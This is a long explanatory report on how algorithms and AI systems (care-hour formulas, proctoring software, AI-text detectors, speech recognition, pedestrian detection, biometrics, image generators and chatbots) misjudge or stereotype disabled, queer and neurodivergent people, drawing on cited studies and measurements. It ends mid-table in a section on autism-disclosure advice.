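Home-care formulas, which have to measure how much help someone needs, harm disabled people in a different way, by underestimating their disability.

In 2016 Arkansas replaced nurses' judgement with an algorithm that sorted people into groups by their answers to a long assessment and gave each group a fixed number of weekly hours of help. Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, had her help cut from 56 hours a week to 32. Colin Lecher reported in The Verge in 2018 that the lawsuit that followed revealed two errors: the vendor had used a version that didn't account for diabetes, and the software had handled cerebral palsy incorrectly, which changed the hours of hundreds of people, mostly lowering them.

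A state judge struck down the system in 2018 because Arkansas had not given the public proper notice of the change, and the state later introduced a new assessment. Arkansas had argued that an algorithm was fairer than nurses, who could give different hours of care to people with the same needs. Consistency was a reasonable aim, but an error in how the algorithm codes a condition affects everyone who has it, not just one nurse's clients.

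In *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2016), a federal court ruled that Idaho's formula for the care budgets of adults with developmental disabilities violated their right to due process, partly because the data behind it were unreliable. Idaho had thrown out about two-thirds of its records before building the formula. The people affected could appeal, but the state had not explained their budgets well enough for them to know what to challenge.

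### Software that watches students take exams

Proctoring software records a student through a webcam during an exam taken at home, and some employers use it for hiring tests. It looks for signs of cheating such as a second face, a voice, or eyes that leave the screen. Some products compare each student with the rest of the class:

z = (student's count − class average) ÷ standard deviation

Suppose students in a class look away from the screen 10 times an hour on average, with a standard deviation of 4, and the software flags anyone with a z-score above 2. A student with a neck tic who looks away 30 times an hour has a z-score of 5, so the software flags them. If the software counts total glances instead of hourly rates, extra time granted as an accommodation also makes a student look more suspicious, because someone who looks away at the average rate for three hours will have 50% more glances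 than classmates who finish in two.

*Ableism and Disability Discrimination in New Surveillance Technologies* (2022), by Lydia X. Z. Brown and colleagues at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US nonprofit, describes how exam-monitoring software can wrongly flag disabled students. It can flag the eye movements of blind or autistic students, tics, trips to the toilet, and students who read aloud or use dictation or a screen reader. Worrying about being flagged can also harm students, since one who tries to suppress a tic has less attention left for the exam. The report does not measure how often any of this happens.

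The flag rates that institutions have published do not separate disabled from non-disabled students, but they can be high. In California's bar exam of October 2020, software flagged 3,190 of 8,920 candidates, or 36%. After people reviewed the recordings, the State Bar sent notices of possible violations to 428 candidates, so about 87% of those flagged received no notice.

In a small experiment at the University of Twente, published in 2021, 30 students took an exam monitored by the program Proctorio, and six of them cheated as instructed. The software flagged none of the six. The experiment was too small to give a precise detection rate, but it makes it hard to defend wrongly flagging honest students on the grounds that the software catches cheats.

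### Detectors of AI-written text

AI-text detectors estimate whether a chatbot wrote an essay. Many early ones relied on perplexity, which measures how surprising a language model finds the text:

perplexity = exp(−average of ln P(word | earlier words))

Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is to a language model. If the model gives each word a probability of 1/10, the perplexity is 10, and at 1/50 it is 50. Chatbots choose likely words, so AI detectors use low perplexity as a sign of AI writing. People also write predictably, for example when they reuse phrases, keep to a fixed structure or correct their prose with grammar software. Some autistic and dyslexic students do these things, so there is good reason to expect more false accusations against them.

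There is only weak direct evidence that AI-writing detectors wrongly flag neurodivergent writers more often than others. The best-known study of bias in these detectors concerned second-language writers. Weixin Liang and colleagues (2023) ran 91 essays from an English proficiency exam through seven detectors, which wrongly labelled an average of 61% as AI-written. The detectors made few mistakes on essays by American schoolchildren. The same mechanism could affect neurodivergent writers, but the study doesn't show how often detectors misjudge their work.

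Bloomberg reported in 2024 that Moira Olmsted, an autistic student at Central Methodist University in Missouri, received a zero after an AI-writing detector flagged her work. She explained that autism made her writing formulaic, and the university changed the grade. In the same investigation, two leading detectors wrongly flagged 1% to 2% of 500 essays written before ChatGPT's release.

Even with a 1% false-flag rate, a student who submits 40 essays during a degree would have a 33% chance of at least one false flag (1 − 0.99^40) if errors were independent. At a 3% rate, the chance would be 70%. Real errors probably cluster because a student's style stays much the same, so a few students would face repeated accusations while most would face none.

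AI-writing detectors have improved since 2023. Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas of the University of Chicago reported in 2025 that one product, Pangram, almost never flagged longer human-written passages. A university could check whether that holds for disabled students by running essays from before late 2022 through its detector and comparing the results for students who were registered for disability support with those for classmates on the same course.

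### Do human reviewers correct the scores?

Agencies and proctoring companies both defend their software by saying that it only directs reviewers' attention and that a person makes the decision. The strength of that defence depends on what the reviewer sees and has time to do.

DWP has taken precautions that should limit automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's output. Its staff don't see the risk rating or know that the model flagged a request, and they also receive some low-risk requests. Computer Weekly asked whether DWP had measured this bias but had received no response by publication.

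French inspectors don't see the scores either, but they work from lists sorted by score. They check almost every file in the top 1%, according to minutes of CNAF's AI ethics committee quoted in the claimants' filing. For those households, the score in practice determines whether a check takes place, although a person decides the findings. The claimants argue that the score is therefore an automated decision under EU data protection law. They cite a 2023 ruling in which the EU's top court took that view of a credit score. The Défenseur des droits, the French ombudsman, has also questioned how much humans contribute to decisions that agencies call "partly automated".

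The best evidence in favour of reviewers comes from Allegheny County. Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues found in 2020 that when a technical fault showed hotline staff some wrong scores, staff were less likely to follow them than correct ones. Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues calculated in 2022 that the tool alone would have produced a gap of 20 percentage points between the investigation rates for Black and white children, and that staff decisions reduced it to 9. Neither study examined disability. The staff had other information about each family and the authority to disagree with the tool, and reviewers without those would probably do worse.

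Universities have had trouble getting instructors to review proctoring results. An audit at the University of Iowa found that only 14% of instructors reviewed the results they received from ProctorU, a proctoring company that stopped selling fully automated proctoring in 2021. Flags that instructors never open may not harm students, but an instructor who reads only the summary may accuse a student without watching the recording.

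A careful reviewer also can't undo harm caused by the review itself. In Disability News Service's *DWP destroyed my life, says disabled woman repeatedly forced through universal credit* (2026), a claimant describes the damage done by repeated checks that DWP carried out although it knew of her history of suicidal thoughts. Her account doesn't establish how DWP selected her. But if a model sends more disabled people into the same process, some of them will be harmed even when the reviewer finds nothing wrong.

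## How well do speech and movement recognition work for disabled people?

Dictation programs, automatic captions and phone menus depend on speech recognition, which is also the first step in the scoring that the HireVue complaint describes. People who can't use a keyboard need software that recognises their speech, and deaf people who follow meetings through captions need it to recognise the speech of the other participants.

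### How researchers count errors

The usual measure is the word error rate. Researchers compare the software's transcript with a correct one and count the words it replaced (S), left out (D) and added (I). They divide the total by N, the number of words in the correct transcript:

word error rate = (S + D + I) ÷ N

A transcript with more word errors can be easier to understand. *The Interspeech 2025 Speech Accessibility Project Challenge* (Zheng, Phukon and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone saying "how do you spell exercise". A system that writes "how do you feel exercise" has replaced one of the five words, so its error rate is 1 ÷ 5 = 20%. A system that writes "how to spell exercise" has replaced "do" with "to" and left out "you", so its error rate is 2 ÷ 5 = 40%. Most readers would understand only the second transcript. It scored 90% on a measure of meaning fitted to human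 ratings, and the first scored 42%.

Word error rate is an especially poor measure of captions for deaf readers. Researchers usually delete punctuation before they compare transcripts, so that differences of style don't count as errors. A caption that changes "No, surgery is needed" to "No surgery is needed" therefore has an error rate of zero. A hearing viewer can hear the pause, but a deaf viewer may have only the text. The rate also doesn't reflect whether captions arrive late or show who is speaking, and a missing "not" raises it no more than a missing "the".

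In 2017, Sushant Kafle and Matt Huenerfauth proposed an alternative to the word error rate that weights each error by how much it is likely to damage understanding. It matched the judgements of deaf and hard-of-hearing readers better than the word error rate did. Pragt, van Hengel and colleagues (2022), in *Preliminary Evaluation of Automated Speech Recognition Apps for the Hearing Impaired*, tested four captioning apps on standard Dutch hearing tests. According to the editorial *Digital hearing healthcare*, they concluded that neither those tests nor the usual error measures can show how much an app helps a deaf person.

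The word error rate can also make a transcript look worse than it is. Alsayegh and Masood (2025) point out in *Benchmarking Commercial Speech Recognition and Multimodal Large Language Models on Dysarthric Speech* that writing "medication" for "medicine" counts as much as writing "medication" for "celebration". Some researchers therefore prefer the character error rate, which is calculated with the same formula but on letters instead of words. It is usually lower, so the two rates can't be compared directly.

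### Deaf speakers

Many deaf people speak differently because they hear little of their own voice. Developers have trained speech recognisers largely on hearing people, as Fok, Kaur and colleagues explain in *Towards more robust speech interactions for deaf and hard of hearing users*. Robin Zhao and colleagues measured the effect in a 2024 study, and the ACLU cites its 50% error rate for deaf and hard-of-hearing speakers against HireVue. According to the ACLU, several systems performed ten times worse for these speakers, which implies an error rate of about 5% for hearing speakers.

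Deaf people's speech varies widely, and so does how hard it is to recognize. In *Deaf and Hard of Hearing Access to Intelligent Personal Assistants* (2026), Amazon's Alexa made no errors for half of the deaf participants and had an error rate below 10% for another quarter. Alexa's task is easier because only a limited number of word sequences make sense as commands. The researchers warn that general transcription software, which has to allow for almost any sentence, still struggles with deaf speech.

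Training speech recognition on a small amount of someone's own speech can reduce its errors. *EvolveCaptions* (Wu and Jain, 2025) describes a system in which hearing people correct the captions during a conversation. The system then gives the deaf speaker short phrases to record, chosen to cover the sounds it got wrong, and retrains on them. In a preliminary test, four rounds cut the word error rate from 53% to 27%, but the software still got about a quarter of the words wrong. Another 2025 paper, also titled *EvolveCaptions*, reports a test with 12 deaf and hard-of-hearing speakers. Errors fell for all of them within an hour, after an average of five minutes of recording each.

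### People who stutter

A stutter can repeat a sound, stretch it or block it for a moment. In *Lost in Transcription*, Mujtaba, Mahapatra and colleagues (2024) tested six speech recognition systems, including ones from Google, IBM and Microsoft, on about two hours of stuttered speech. All six transcribed the stuttered speech less accurately than the same words spoken without a stutter. But the fluent version used a synthetic voice, so part of the difference may reflect clearer audio.

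In *J-j-j-just Stutter*, Sridhar and Wu (2025), who both stutter, ran 2,621 three-second podcast clips through two versions of OpenAI's Whisper. They had to correct the stutter labels on 653 clips because earlier annotators had often confused stuttering with ordinary hesitation.

| | Whisper v2 (2022) | Whisper v3 (2023) |
|---|---|---|
| Word error rate, fluent clips | 23.4% | 23.0% |
| Word error rate, stuttered clips | 48.9% | 42.0% |
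| Invented text, fluent clips | 3.3% | 0.9% |
| Invented text, stuttered clips | 14% | 2.9% |

The clips last only three seconds and give the software little context, which probably explains the high error rate even for fluent speech. The gap in error rates between fluent and stuttered clips is more informative, and it shrank from about 25 percentage points to 19. The software also invented text much less often, but some of what it invented was insulting. For example, version 3 transcribed one stuttered "earth" as a string of "oink"s.

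The table's error rates for stuttered speech compare Whisper's output with what the speaker meant to say. Researchers can also compare a model's output with the words as spoken, including every repetition. *What Counts as an Error?* (Toyin, Umesh and Aldarmaki, 2026) scored 11 freely available models both ways on 3,430 samples. NVIDIA's Canary was best at recovering the intended words, with an error rate of 13.85%. Another NVIDIA model was best at recording the words as spoken, with an error rate of 17.2%, but ranked fifth on the intended words.

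The ranking changes because Canary uses the words it has already written to predict the next one, which helps it leave out repetitions. The other model relies more on the sound at each moment. Someone dictating an email would probably prefer Canary, but a speech therapist needs the repetitions in the transcript. Some people who stutter also want a transcript to show how they speak. Whisper v3 was worse than v2 at keeping repeated words.

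### People with dysarthria

Dysarthria is speech affected by weak or poorly controlled muscles. Its causes include cerebral palsy, Parkinson's disease, stroke and ALS (a progressive disease of the nerves that control movement). In September 2025 Alsayegh and Masood tested eight commercial systems on 732 recordings of eight speakers.

| Severity | Speakers | Best system's word error rate | Worst system's word error rate |
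|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 2 | 0.9% | 7.6% |
| Moderate | 2 | 17.7% | 31.6% |
| Severe | 4 | 51.8% | 68.8% |

The best systems did about as well on mild dysarthria as on typical speech, but every system got more than half the words wrong on severe dysarthria. These averages are rough because there were so few speakers. The four with severe dysarthria had average error rates across systems ranging from 49% to 78%. The test also left out phrases of one or two words, so it doesn't show whether someone could turn on a light by voice.

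OpenAI's GPT-4o sometimes answered severely dysarthric speech in another language. Telling it to transcribe the English verbatim cut its error rate from 60.1% to about 53%. Similar instructions did not consistently help Google's Gemini models and sometimes made them less accurate.

### What disabled speakers' recordings have achieved

Until recently, developers had few recordings of dysarthric speech to train on. The largest public English collection suited to standard tests held 22 hours from 16 speakers. Zheng and colleagues report that between 2008 and 2023, the lowest published error rate fell to a third of its starting level for dysarthric speech and to a fifth for other speech. The error rate for dysarthric speech therefore grew by about two-thirds relative to the rate for other speech (5 ÷ 3 ≈ 1.67).

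The Speech Accessibility Project at the University of Illinois, funded by Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft, set out to fill this gap. The project says about 2,000 people had sent it recordings by the end of September 2025. Microsoft used the data to retrain its commercial speech recognition service and reported accuracy gains of 18% to 60%, depending on the speaker's disability (Speech Accessibility Project, 2025). It also checked that accuracy on typical speech had not fallen.

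The Speech Accessibility Project's first contest gave researchers recordings from 424 people and tested their systems on 100 other speakers saying sentences that were not in the training data. The winning system had a word error rate of 8.11%, compared with 17.82% for an unmodified version of Whisper. Nearly three-quarters of the training speech came from people with Parkinson's disease, so the result is weaker evidence of how well the system works for people with other conditions. For its second contest, in 2026, the project balanced the conditions better and made the character error rate the main measure because it agrees better with human judgement.

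In *Fine-Tuning a Transducer for Impaired Speech*, Nguyen, Dinh and Phan (2026) describe entering that contest with a public NVIDIA model that they trained further on about 950 hours of the project's recordings. They then studied a version of the model on 124 speakers who were not in its training data, grouped by how many errors Whisper made on each person's speech. The table covers only sentences that were also absent from the training data.

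| Whisper's character error rate for the speaker | Speakers | Before training on disabled speakers | After | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 5% | 37 | 2.4% | 1.9% | 20% |
| 5–15% | 38 | 5.6% | 4.0% | 27% |
| 15–30% | 23 | 17.0% | 10.9% | 36% |
| 30% or more | 26 | 51.9% | 30.6% | 41% |

The model improved recognition most for people whose speech software had transcribed least accurately, but it still got nearly a third of their letters wrong. Average contest scores can hide this high error rate, partly because the same prompts often appear in both training and test data. For speakers who were not in the training data, the model's character error rate was 2.6% on sentences it had trained on and 6.4% on other sentences. Similar models could transcribe live speech on an ordinary processor with a delay of about a second, so expensive hardware is no longer the main obstacle.

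Commercial products have improved too. In July 2026, Zoom tested its own transcription service and seven others on the project's recordings. Xuedong Huang, Zoom's chief technology officer, reports in *What the Speech Accessibility Project teaches us about the future of speech* (2026) that Zoom's service had a word error rate of 5.72%, while the others ranged from 12% to 22%. He says the company did not tune the service for this test, but not whether its general training included the project's recordings, which would make the comparison less fair.

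For people with the most severe dysarthria, a model trained on their own speech may work better than a general one. *DIY Customized Speech Recognition for a Person with Speech Disabilities* (2026) reports that a standard Whisper model got about half of a man named Paulo's words and 26% of the characters wrong. After training on 765 sentences he recorded, a larger version got about 5% of the characters wrong. *Adapting Foundation ASR Models to Dysarthric Speech* (2026) reports word error rates of 9.7% and 7.8% for a German speaker whose brain disease makes his speech hard even for people to understand. But recording hundreds of sentences is tiring for someone who finds speaking difficult, and a person with ALS may have to do it again as their voice changes.

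### Why unusual inputs fail

A model learns to make few errors on average across its training data. If a share p of that data is unusual speech, then

average error = (1 − p) × error on common speech + p × error on unusual speech

Suppose one recording in 1,000 contains unusual speech, and the model gets half the words in those recordings wrong. Halving that error rate to 25% would lower the average error rate by only 0.025 percentage points, about as much as cutting the error rate on common speech from 5% to 4.975%. Training therefore does little to correct even very large errors on rare inputs.

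*Beyond Word Error Rate* (2026) used recordings of 107 people who read the same passage normally and in a whisper. One speech recognition system's error rate rose from 1.5% to 11.5% when they whispered, mostly because it left words out. The readers and the text stayed the same, so the change in voice must explain the difference.

In *When Audio-Language Models Fail to Leverage Multimodal Context for Dysarthric Speech Recognition*, Moure, Pokel and colleagues (2026) gave ten models information about the speaker, such as their diagnosis. This rarely helped and often made the transcript worse. In further tests on two models, unrelated text of the same length worsened the transcripts almost as much as the clinical description did, which suggests that the models were reacting to the extra text rather than its content. Training one model on dysarthric speech cut its error rate from 13.9% to 6.7%.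 Moure and colleagues conclude that the models lack examples of dysarthric speech and that nothing fundamental prevents them from learning it.

Adding training examples helps less when disabled people differ greatly from one another. A model's training data may include a thousand people with slurred speech but nobody who sounds like the next user. Common data-cleaning methods can make this worse by discarding outliers, and Wang and colleagues cite a warning that systems may treat disabled people's input as outliers.

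### The wheelchair user who moved backwards

Jutta Treviranus, who directs the Inclusive Design Research Centre at OCAD University in Toronto, described the best-known example of this problem in a 2018 essay. She tested models meant to guide automated vehicles through intersections, using the case of a friend who moves her wheelchair backwards by pushing with her feet. All the models would have driven into her friend. The developers said the models had not yet seen enough wheelchairs and invited Treviranus back after more training. When she tested them again, the models still would have run her friend over, and with greater confidence than before.

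Treviranus presumed that the added data showed wheelchairs moving forwards, which made the models more confident that her friend would move out of the way. If so, training on how most wheelchair users move made the models worse at predicting the movements of someone who moves differently. That is plausible, but the evidence is thin. Her essay does not name the developers or the models, or give the number of trials. Later writers have often repeated the story, but it rests on her account. The tests were simulations, and no vehicle hit anyone.

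In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test vehicle killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the software had switched between classifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle and something else, and that its design did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. Herzberg was not using a mobility aid, but her death shows that software designed around only a few ways of moving can be dangerous.

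Later measurements have mostly covered other groups. In 2023 Xinyue Li and colleagues tested eight pedestrian detectors and found that they missed children about 20 percentage points more often than adults. Li's team did not report results for wheelchair users. In 2021 a Boston University team built a simulated city with wheelchair and cane users, partly because real images of them were scarce.

In 2024 Hee Jae Kim and colleagues, also at Boston University, recorded 11 blind people walking eight city routes. Blind pedestrians may veer from a straight line or explore a kerb with a cane, and existing models predicted their movements poorly. The study did not test whether a car would detect them. None of these studies measured how often a vehicle now on the road fails to detect a wheelchair user. Manufacturers could measure this on a closed track with dummies in different kinds of wheelchair,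 moving in different directions.

### Face and fingerprint logins

Fingerprint readers usually need a finger held flat and still, which can be impossible for someone with a tremor or a clenched hand. Face logins are designed for a certain angle, but a phone fixed to a wheelchair may capture its owner's face from below. Shaun Kane, Anhong Guo and Meredith Ringel Morris collected accounts of trouble with such sensors in a 2020 survey of 40 adults with physical disabilities. The accounts can't show how common such failures are.

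Some systems reject a face before they try to match it. In 2025 Wired interviewed people with facial differences about identity checks. Autumn Gardiner, who has a rare condition that affects her facial muscles, told the magazine that a camera at a Connecticut licence office kept rejecting her photographs while other people watched.

When a face scan wrongly rejects someone who can type a PIN instead, they lose some time and perhaps some dignity. If a bank or benefits office accepts only a face scan, the same error can cut someone off from their money. Loosening the match for everyone would also let more strangers into accounts, so companies need to offer another way to log in.

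### Output that users cannot check

Blind users who can't check an app's description of a photograph often have to rely on whether it sounds plausible. In a 2017 study by Haley MacLeod and colleagues, blind participants tended to trust automatic descriptions of pictures on Twitter even when the descriptions didn't fit the tweet, and invented explanations to connect the two. Wording that stressed the software's uncertainty made people more sceptical.

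Rahaf Alharbi and colleagues interviewed 26 blind people about such errors in 2024. Participants checked the apps by testing them on things they already knew, using touch or other senses, asking sighted people, and comparing apps. Comparing apps works well only if they make different mistakes. If two apps are each wrong 10% of the time and their errors are independent, both will be wrong about 1% of the time (0.10 × 0.10). But apps trained on similar pictures may often make the same mistakes, in which case their agreement is weak evidence that they are right.

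Deaf caption readers face the same difficulty with sound. In one sample that Toyin and colleagues examined, Canary transcribed a speaker's mention of the Callier Center as "calgary center". A reader would have recognized nonsense as an error, but has no such clue when the wrong name is believable. Software that uses context to produce smoother sentences may therefore make fewer mistakes but leave the remaining ones harder to notice.

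## How do chatbots and image generators portray and advise queer, disabled and neurodivergent people?

Image generators have to add details that a prompt leaves out. If someone asks for a photo of "a disabled person", the software has to supply the person's age, sex, race, expression and surroundings. Chatbots fill similar gaps when they write about a disabled character or advise a user who mentions being autistic. Both draw on whatever was common in their training data, so their output can contain stereotypes that nobody asked for.

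### Stories about disabled people

Some early chatbots treated disability as bad news. In 2022, Eric Michael Smith and colleagues reported that when a user called himself an autistic dad, a model replied, "I'm sorry to hear that." In 2023, Vinitha Gadiraju and colleagues asked 56 disabled people in 19 focus groups to question a chatbot about disability and mark up its answers.

Participants rarely found the text blatantly offensive, but they recognised characters from the media, such as the disabled person whose courage inspires others or who needs rescuing by a non-disabled person. *When Disability Disclosure Travels* (2026) sums up their verdict as "subtly offensive and reductive". A toxicity filter would probably pass most such text, just as Perspective passed the condescending hiring conversations.

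By 2024, language models had become overly cheerful when writing as disabled people. In *Shiny Stories, Hidden Struggles*, Bombieri, Ponzetto and Rospocher (2026) asked three models from that period to imagine being a person with a disability and write a social media post introducing themselves. Each model wrote 360 of these posts and another 360 as a person with no stated disability. The researchers compared the posts written as disabled people with Reddit posts in which disabled people introduced themselves. The Reddit posts often described serious difficulties, sometimes in language that suggested depression, while the models' posts tended to downplay these difficulties or leave them out.

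Part of that gap may exist because people often post on Reddit when something is wrong and they want support. Comparing the two sets of generated posts avoids this problem, and it showed that the models associated topics such as careers and entertainment more with the person who had no stated disability.

### Image generators and the wheelchair

In 2024 Kelly Avery Mack and colleagues held eight focus groups in which 25 disabled people assessed generated images. The paper's title, *They Only Care to Show Us the Wheelchair*, sums up the participants' main complaint. *Investigating Disability Representations in Text-to-Image Models* (2026) describes other early research in which image generators mostly showed disabled people as elderly, sad wheelchair users and defaulted to white people.

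Newer generators still do much of this. For *Beyond wheelchairs and blindfolds*, Lichtenberg, Gatt and Masthoff (2026) wrote 352 prompts, such as "Photo of a disabled Person reading a book", and ran each one 20 times on 17 models, from old versions of Stable Diffusion to Google's Nano Banana and OpenAI's GPT-Image-1-mini. Software then cropped each picture to the main person, captioned it, and sorted the pictures into ten groups by similarity.

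In two of the ten groups, "wheelchair" headed the list of common caption words. These groups held 12.1% and 10.4% of all the pictures, and prompts with the word "disabled" had produced 43% of the first group and 38% of the second. Such prompts made up one-eighth of the total, so the share of "disabled" pictures that landed in a wheelchair group was about

(0.121 × 0.43 + 0.104 × 0.38) ÷ 0.125 = 0.73

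Among US adults, cognitive impairments (13.8%) are more common than mobility impairments (12.2%), and most people with a mobility impairment do not use a wheelchair. Older white women appeared about 11 times as often in generated pictures when the prompt included the word "disabled" as when it mentioned no impairment, and young white women appeared about a third as often.

A developer who picks the image generator with the best CLIPScore, a standard quality measure, could end up with the one that draws the most wheelchairs. Developers often use CLIPScore to check whether a picture fits its prompt. It turns the picture and the text into lists of numbers and measures how closely they match. In the study, the two wheelchair groups had the highest average scores, 0.24 and 0.22, while pictures of people doing things such as studying or cooking scored as low as 0.16.

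Developers can reasonably argue that someone who asks for a picture of a disabled person and gets one with no sign of disability may think the software ignored the request. This justifies a visible cue in some pictures, but a generator that returns four at once could vary them. Mack's participants suggested showing a varied set for each prompt.

The 2026 study relied on software for all its judgements, and the team acknowledges that these tools have biases. The study also left out cognitive and intellectual disabilities because they are less visible, so the results don't show how image generators portray autistic people or people with ADHD.

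### Trans and non-binary people in pictures and pronouns

In 2023, Eddie Ungless, Björn Ross and Anne Lauscher compared how three image generators depicted cisgender people (those who are not trans) and people of other gender identities. Pictures of some trans and non-binary identities looked less human and were more stereotyped and sexualised. Trans and non-binary people in the accompanying survey widely rejected simple blocks on offensive content. Blocking the word "trans", for instance, would remove every picture of a trans person, including those that aren't sexualised. Respondents wanted better training data, a say in development and more control over the results.

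Chatbots can also misgender people. The benchmark MISGENDERED (2023) tests whether models use a person's stated pronouns. For example, a model is told that Aamari uses "xe" and "xem", then has to fill in the missing pronoun in a sentence about Aamari. "Xe" is a neopronoun, a newer alternative to "he", "she" and "they". Without worked examples, the models averaged 75.9% correct for "he" and "she", 31.0% for "they" and 7.6% for neopronouns. The March 2023 version of ChatGPT did best, with around 75% correct on the rarer pronouns.

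In *Do They Understand Them?*, Tang, Ding and colleagues (2025) repeated the test on newer models in July 2025. The table gives the share of correct answers.

| Model | "he" | "they" | "xe" | "xe", after worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 96.3% | 98.2% | 96.1% | 98.8% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 90.2% | 99.1% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 87.3% | 94.2% | 71.5% | 97.7% |
| Qwen-Turbo | 88.8% | 64.4% | 55.7% | 74.8% |
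| DeepSeek-V3 | 21.0% | 24.0% | 46.5% | 92.6% |

The two strongest models had almost solved this task. DeepSeek-V3's low scores probably reflect trouble with the task itself, since it failed even on "he" and improved sharply when given examples.

The same models did less well when a person's name and pronoun suggested different genders. Tang and colleagues gave them sentences about a named person and asked whether the person was male, female or non-binary. When a person with a typically female name was called "he", Claude 4 Sonnet answered "male" only 41.7% of the time and Qwen2.5 52.8%. The models might misgender a trans man who has kept his old name in the same way. The scoring is debatable, though, because it counts every "he" as male and every neopronoun as non-binary, and pronouns do not determine a person's gender.

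Models can also avoid the problem by leaving pronouns out. *Gender Inclusivity Fairness Index (GIFI)* (2025) gives an example in which GPT-4o wrote "the auditor" instead of a pronoun. Most of the models in that study, many of them older, tended to replace neopronouns with "he" or "she", while Gemini 1.5 Flash used "they" more than the others. Filling a gap one sentence after reading someone's pronouns is easier than using them correctly throughout a long conversation.

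### How WinoQueer measures bias

A model can get someone's pronouns right and still associate queer people with insults. WinoQueer, which Virginia Felkner and colleagues published in 2023, tests for such associations. The team asked 295 queer people which stereotypes they had encountered and turned the answers into 45,540 pairs of sentences. In one pair, the sentences are identical except that the first calls LGBTQ people sinful and the second calls heterosexual people sinful.

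For each sentence, the test adds up how predictable the model finds the words that both versions share:

score = sum of ln P(shared word | other words in the sentence)

Some models see the whole sentence apart from the hidden word, while others see only the words before it. The test does not score the identity words themselves, because "heterosexual" and "LGBTQ" differ in how often people write them. The bias score is then

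bias score = pairs in which the stereotype scores higher ÷ all pairs

If a model gives "sinful" a probability of 0.02 after "LGBTQ people are" and 0.01 after "heterosexual people are", the pair counts as biased. It would also count if the probabilities were 0.0101 and 0.0100. The score therefore measures how often a model leans towards the stereotype, but not how strongly. A score of 50% means that the model leans each way equally often. English models averaged 66.5% in the original study.

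### The German and Dutch versions

Two teams published versions of WinoQueer in other languages in 2026. Morch and Braun (2026), in *Evaluating and Mitigating Anti-LGBTQ Biases in German and Multilingual Language Models*, machine-translated the original and corrected 64% of the translations. Google Translate had often turned "straight" into the German word for a straight line. They also surveyed 103 queer German speakers and built 387 new pairs from what respondents had heard. Respondents most often complained of being told that queerness is a phase or confusion, and that people claim to be queer for attention or because of the media.

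For the Dutch version, *WinoQueer-NL*, Beuk and Spanakis (2026) asked 43 queer Dutch speakers whether they recognised the translated stereotypes. They confirmed 145 of the 171, and another 22, such as having blue hair, came from their own accounts. The final set has 42,906 pairs. The table gives average bias scores across eight models for German and 13 for Dutch.

| Identity | German, translated | German, from the community | Dutch |
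|---|---|---|---|
| Transgender | 64.6% | 63.5% | 74.0% |
| Non-binary | 68.7% | 35.7% | 79.0% |
| Pansexual | 46.6% | 66.1% | 60.1% |
| Bisexual | 44.7% | 54.8% | 59.2% |
| Lesbian | 42.9% | 59.6% | 54.6% |
| Asexual | 47.6% | 63.5% | 50.7% |
| Gay | 56.4% | 58.2% | 37.0% |
| Queer | 51.0% | 66.6% | 40.4% |
| LGBTQ | 39.6% | 56.7% | 45.8% |
| All pairs | 49.3% | 56.3% | 50.5% |

Scores were higher on the German community items than on the translated ones for most identities. Morch and Braun suggest that translated stereotypes sound less like what Germans say, so they match fewer patterns in the training data. German BERT, the one model trained only on German, fits this explanation, because it scored 56.4% on the translated items and 83.0% on the community items. But three of the eight models scored lower on the community items, and the sample is small. When Beuk and Spanakis tested only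 their 22 new Dutch stereotypes, the pattern was similar to that of the full set.

Averages near 50% can hide large biases in opposite directions. For example, Meta's small Llama-3.2-1B favoured the stereotype in 96.4% of Dutch pairs about non-binary people and 5.9% of those about gay people. The 5.9% could reflect the choice of comparison words rather than less bias against gay people. Pairs about trans and non-binary people use "cis" or "cisgender" for comparison, while pairs about gay people use "straight" or "heterosexual". "Cisgender" appears mostly in queer-friendly writing, where insults against cisgender people are rare, which may partly explain the high Dutch scores for pairs about trans and non-binary people.

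Morch and Braun also tried to reduce the bias by training the models further on about 4.9 million words from queer-friendly Mastodon servers and *taz*, a left-wing newspaper. The average score fell by only 1.3 points on the translated pairs, and by nearly 10 on the community pairs. Individual results again varied widely. On the translated pairs, one model's score rose by 17 points. On the community pairs, the score of Meta's OPT-350M for asexual people rose from 9.8% to 84.0%.

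Some of the apparent successes are doubtful too. German BERT's score on community pairs about non-binary people fell from 84.4% to 6.3%, so the model now leaned away from the stereotype more consistently than it had leaned towards it. Adding text about queer people may be more necessary when filters have removed such text before training, but the researchers could not control the direction in which it changed the models.

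These scores are also weak evidence about the chatbots that people use. Most of the models are small or old, and Beuk and Spanakis warn that such scores do not reliably predict how a model behaves in a real task, which researchers have to test directly.

### What chatbots advise after someone discloses autism

Wohn, Çarık and colleagues (2026), in *Are we writing an advice column for Spock here?*, tested how language models give advice about everyday social problems. They started from 12 stereotypes of autistic people, including that they are introverted, obsessive, dangerous, honest or uninterested in romance. For each stereotype, they wrote a dilemma with two reasonable choices, and six language models each wrote 20 variations of it, giving 120 scenarios per stereotype. The same six models then gave advice on every scenario, producing about 345,000 answers.

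In the introversion dilemma, a tired employee whose colleagues have invited them for drinks must choose between resting and bonding with the team. To check that the scenarios tracked introversion, the researchers had the user claim to be introverted (or shy, or similar) in some prompts and extroverted in others. They then compared prompts in which the user disclosed autism with prompts that contained no self-description. Claude 3.5 Haiku gave 1,200 answers in each condition.

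| What the user disclosed | Answers that advised declining |
|---|---|
| Being extroverted | 5% |
| Nothing | 15.5% |
| Being introverted | 56% |
| Being autistic | 74% |

The first and third rows show that the scenario works, because the model's advice depends heavily on introversion. The other two show the effect of disclosing autism. The researchers express this effect as a gap between 0 and 1:

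gap = difference between the two shares ÷ the larger share = (0.743 − 0.155) ÷ 0.743 = 0.79

"Autistic" raised the share more than "introverted" did in five of the six models, and the two had equal effects in the sixth. The models therefore treated an autistic person as at least as likely to need an evening at home as someone who had said they were shy or antisocial.

The trait check succeeded in 64 of 72 combinations of model and stereotype, and disclosing autism significantly changed the advice in 36. The changes were largest and most consistent in four kinds of scenario. The table gives averages across the six models.

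| Advice | Nothing disclosed | Autism disclosed | Largest change in one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decline a social invitation | 35% | 74% | Claude 3.5 Haiku, 16% to 74% |
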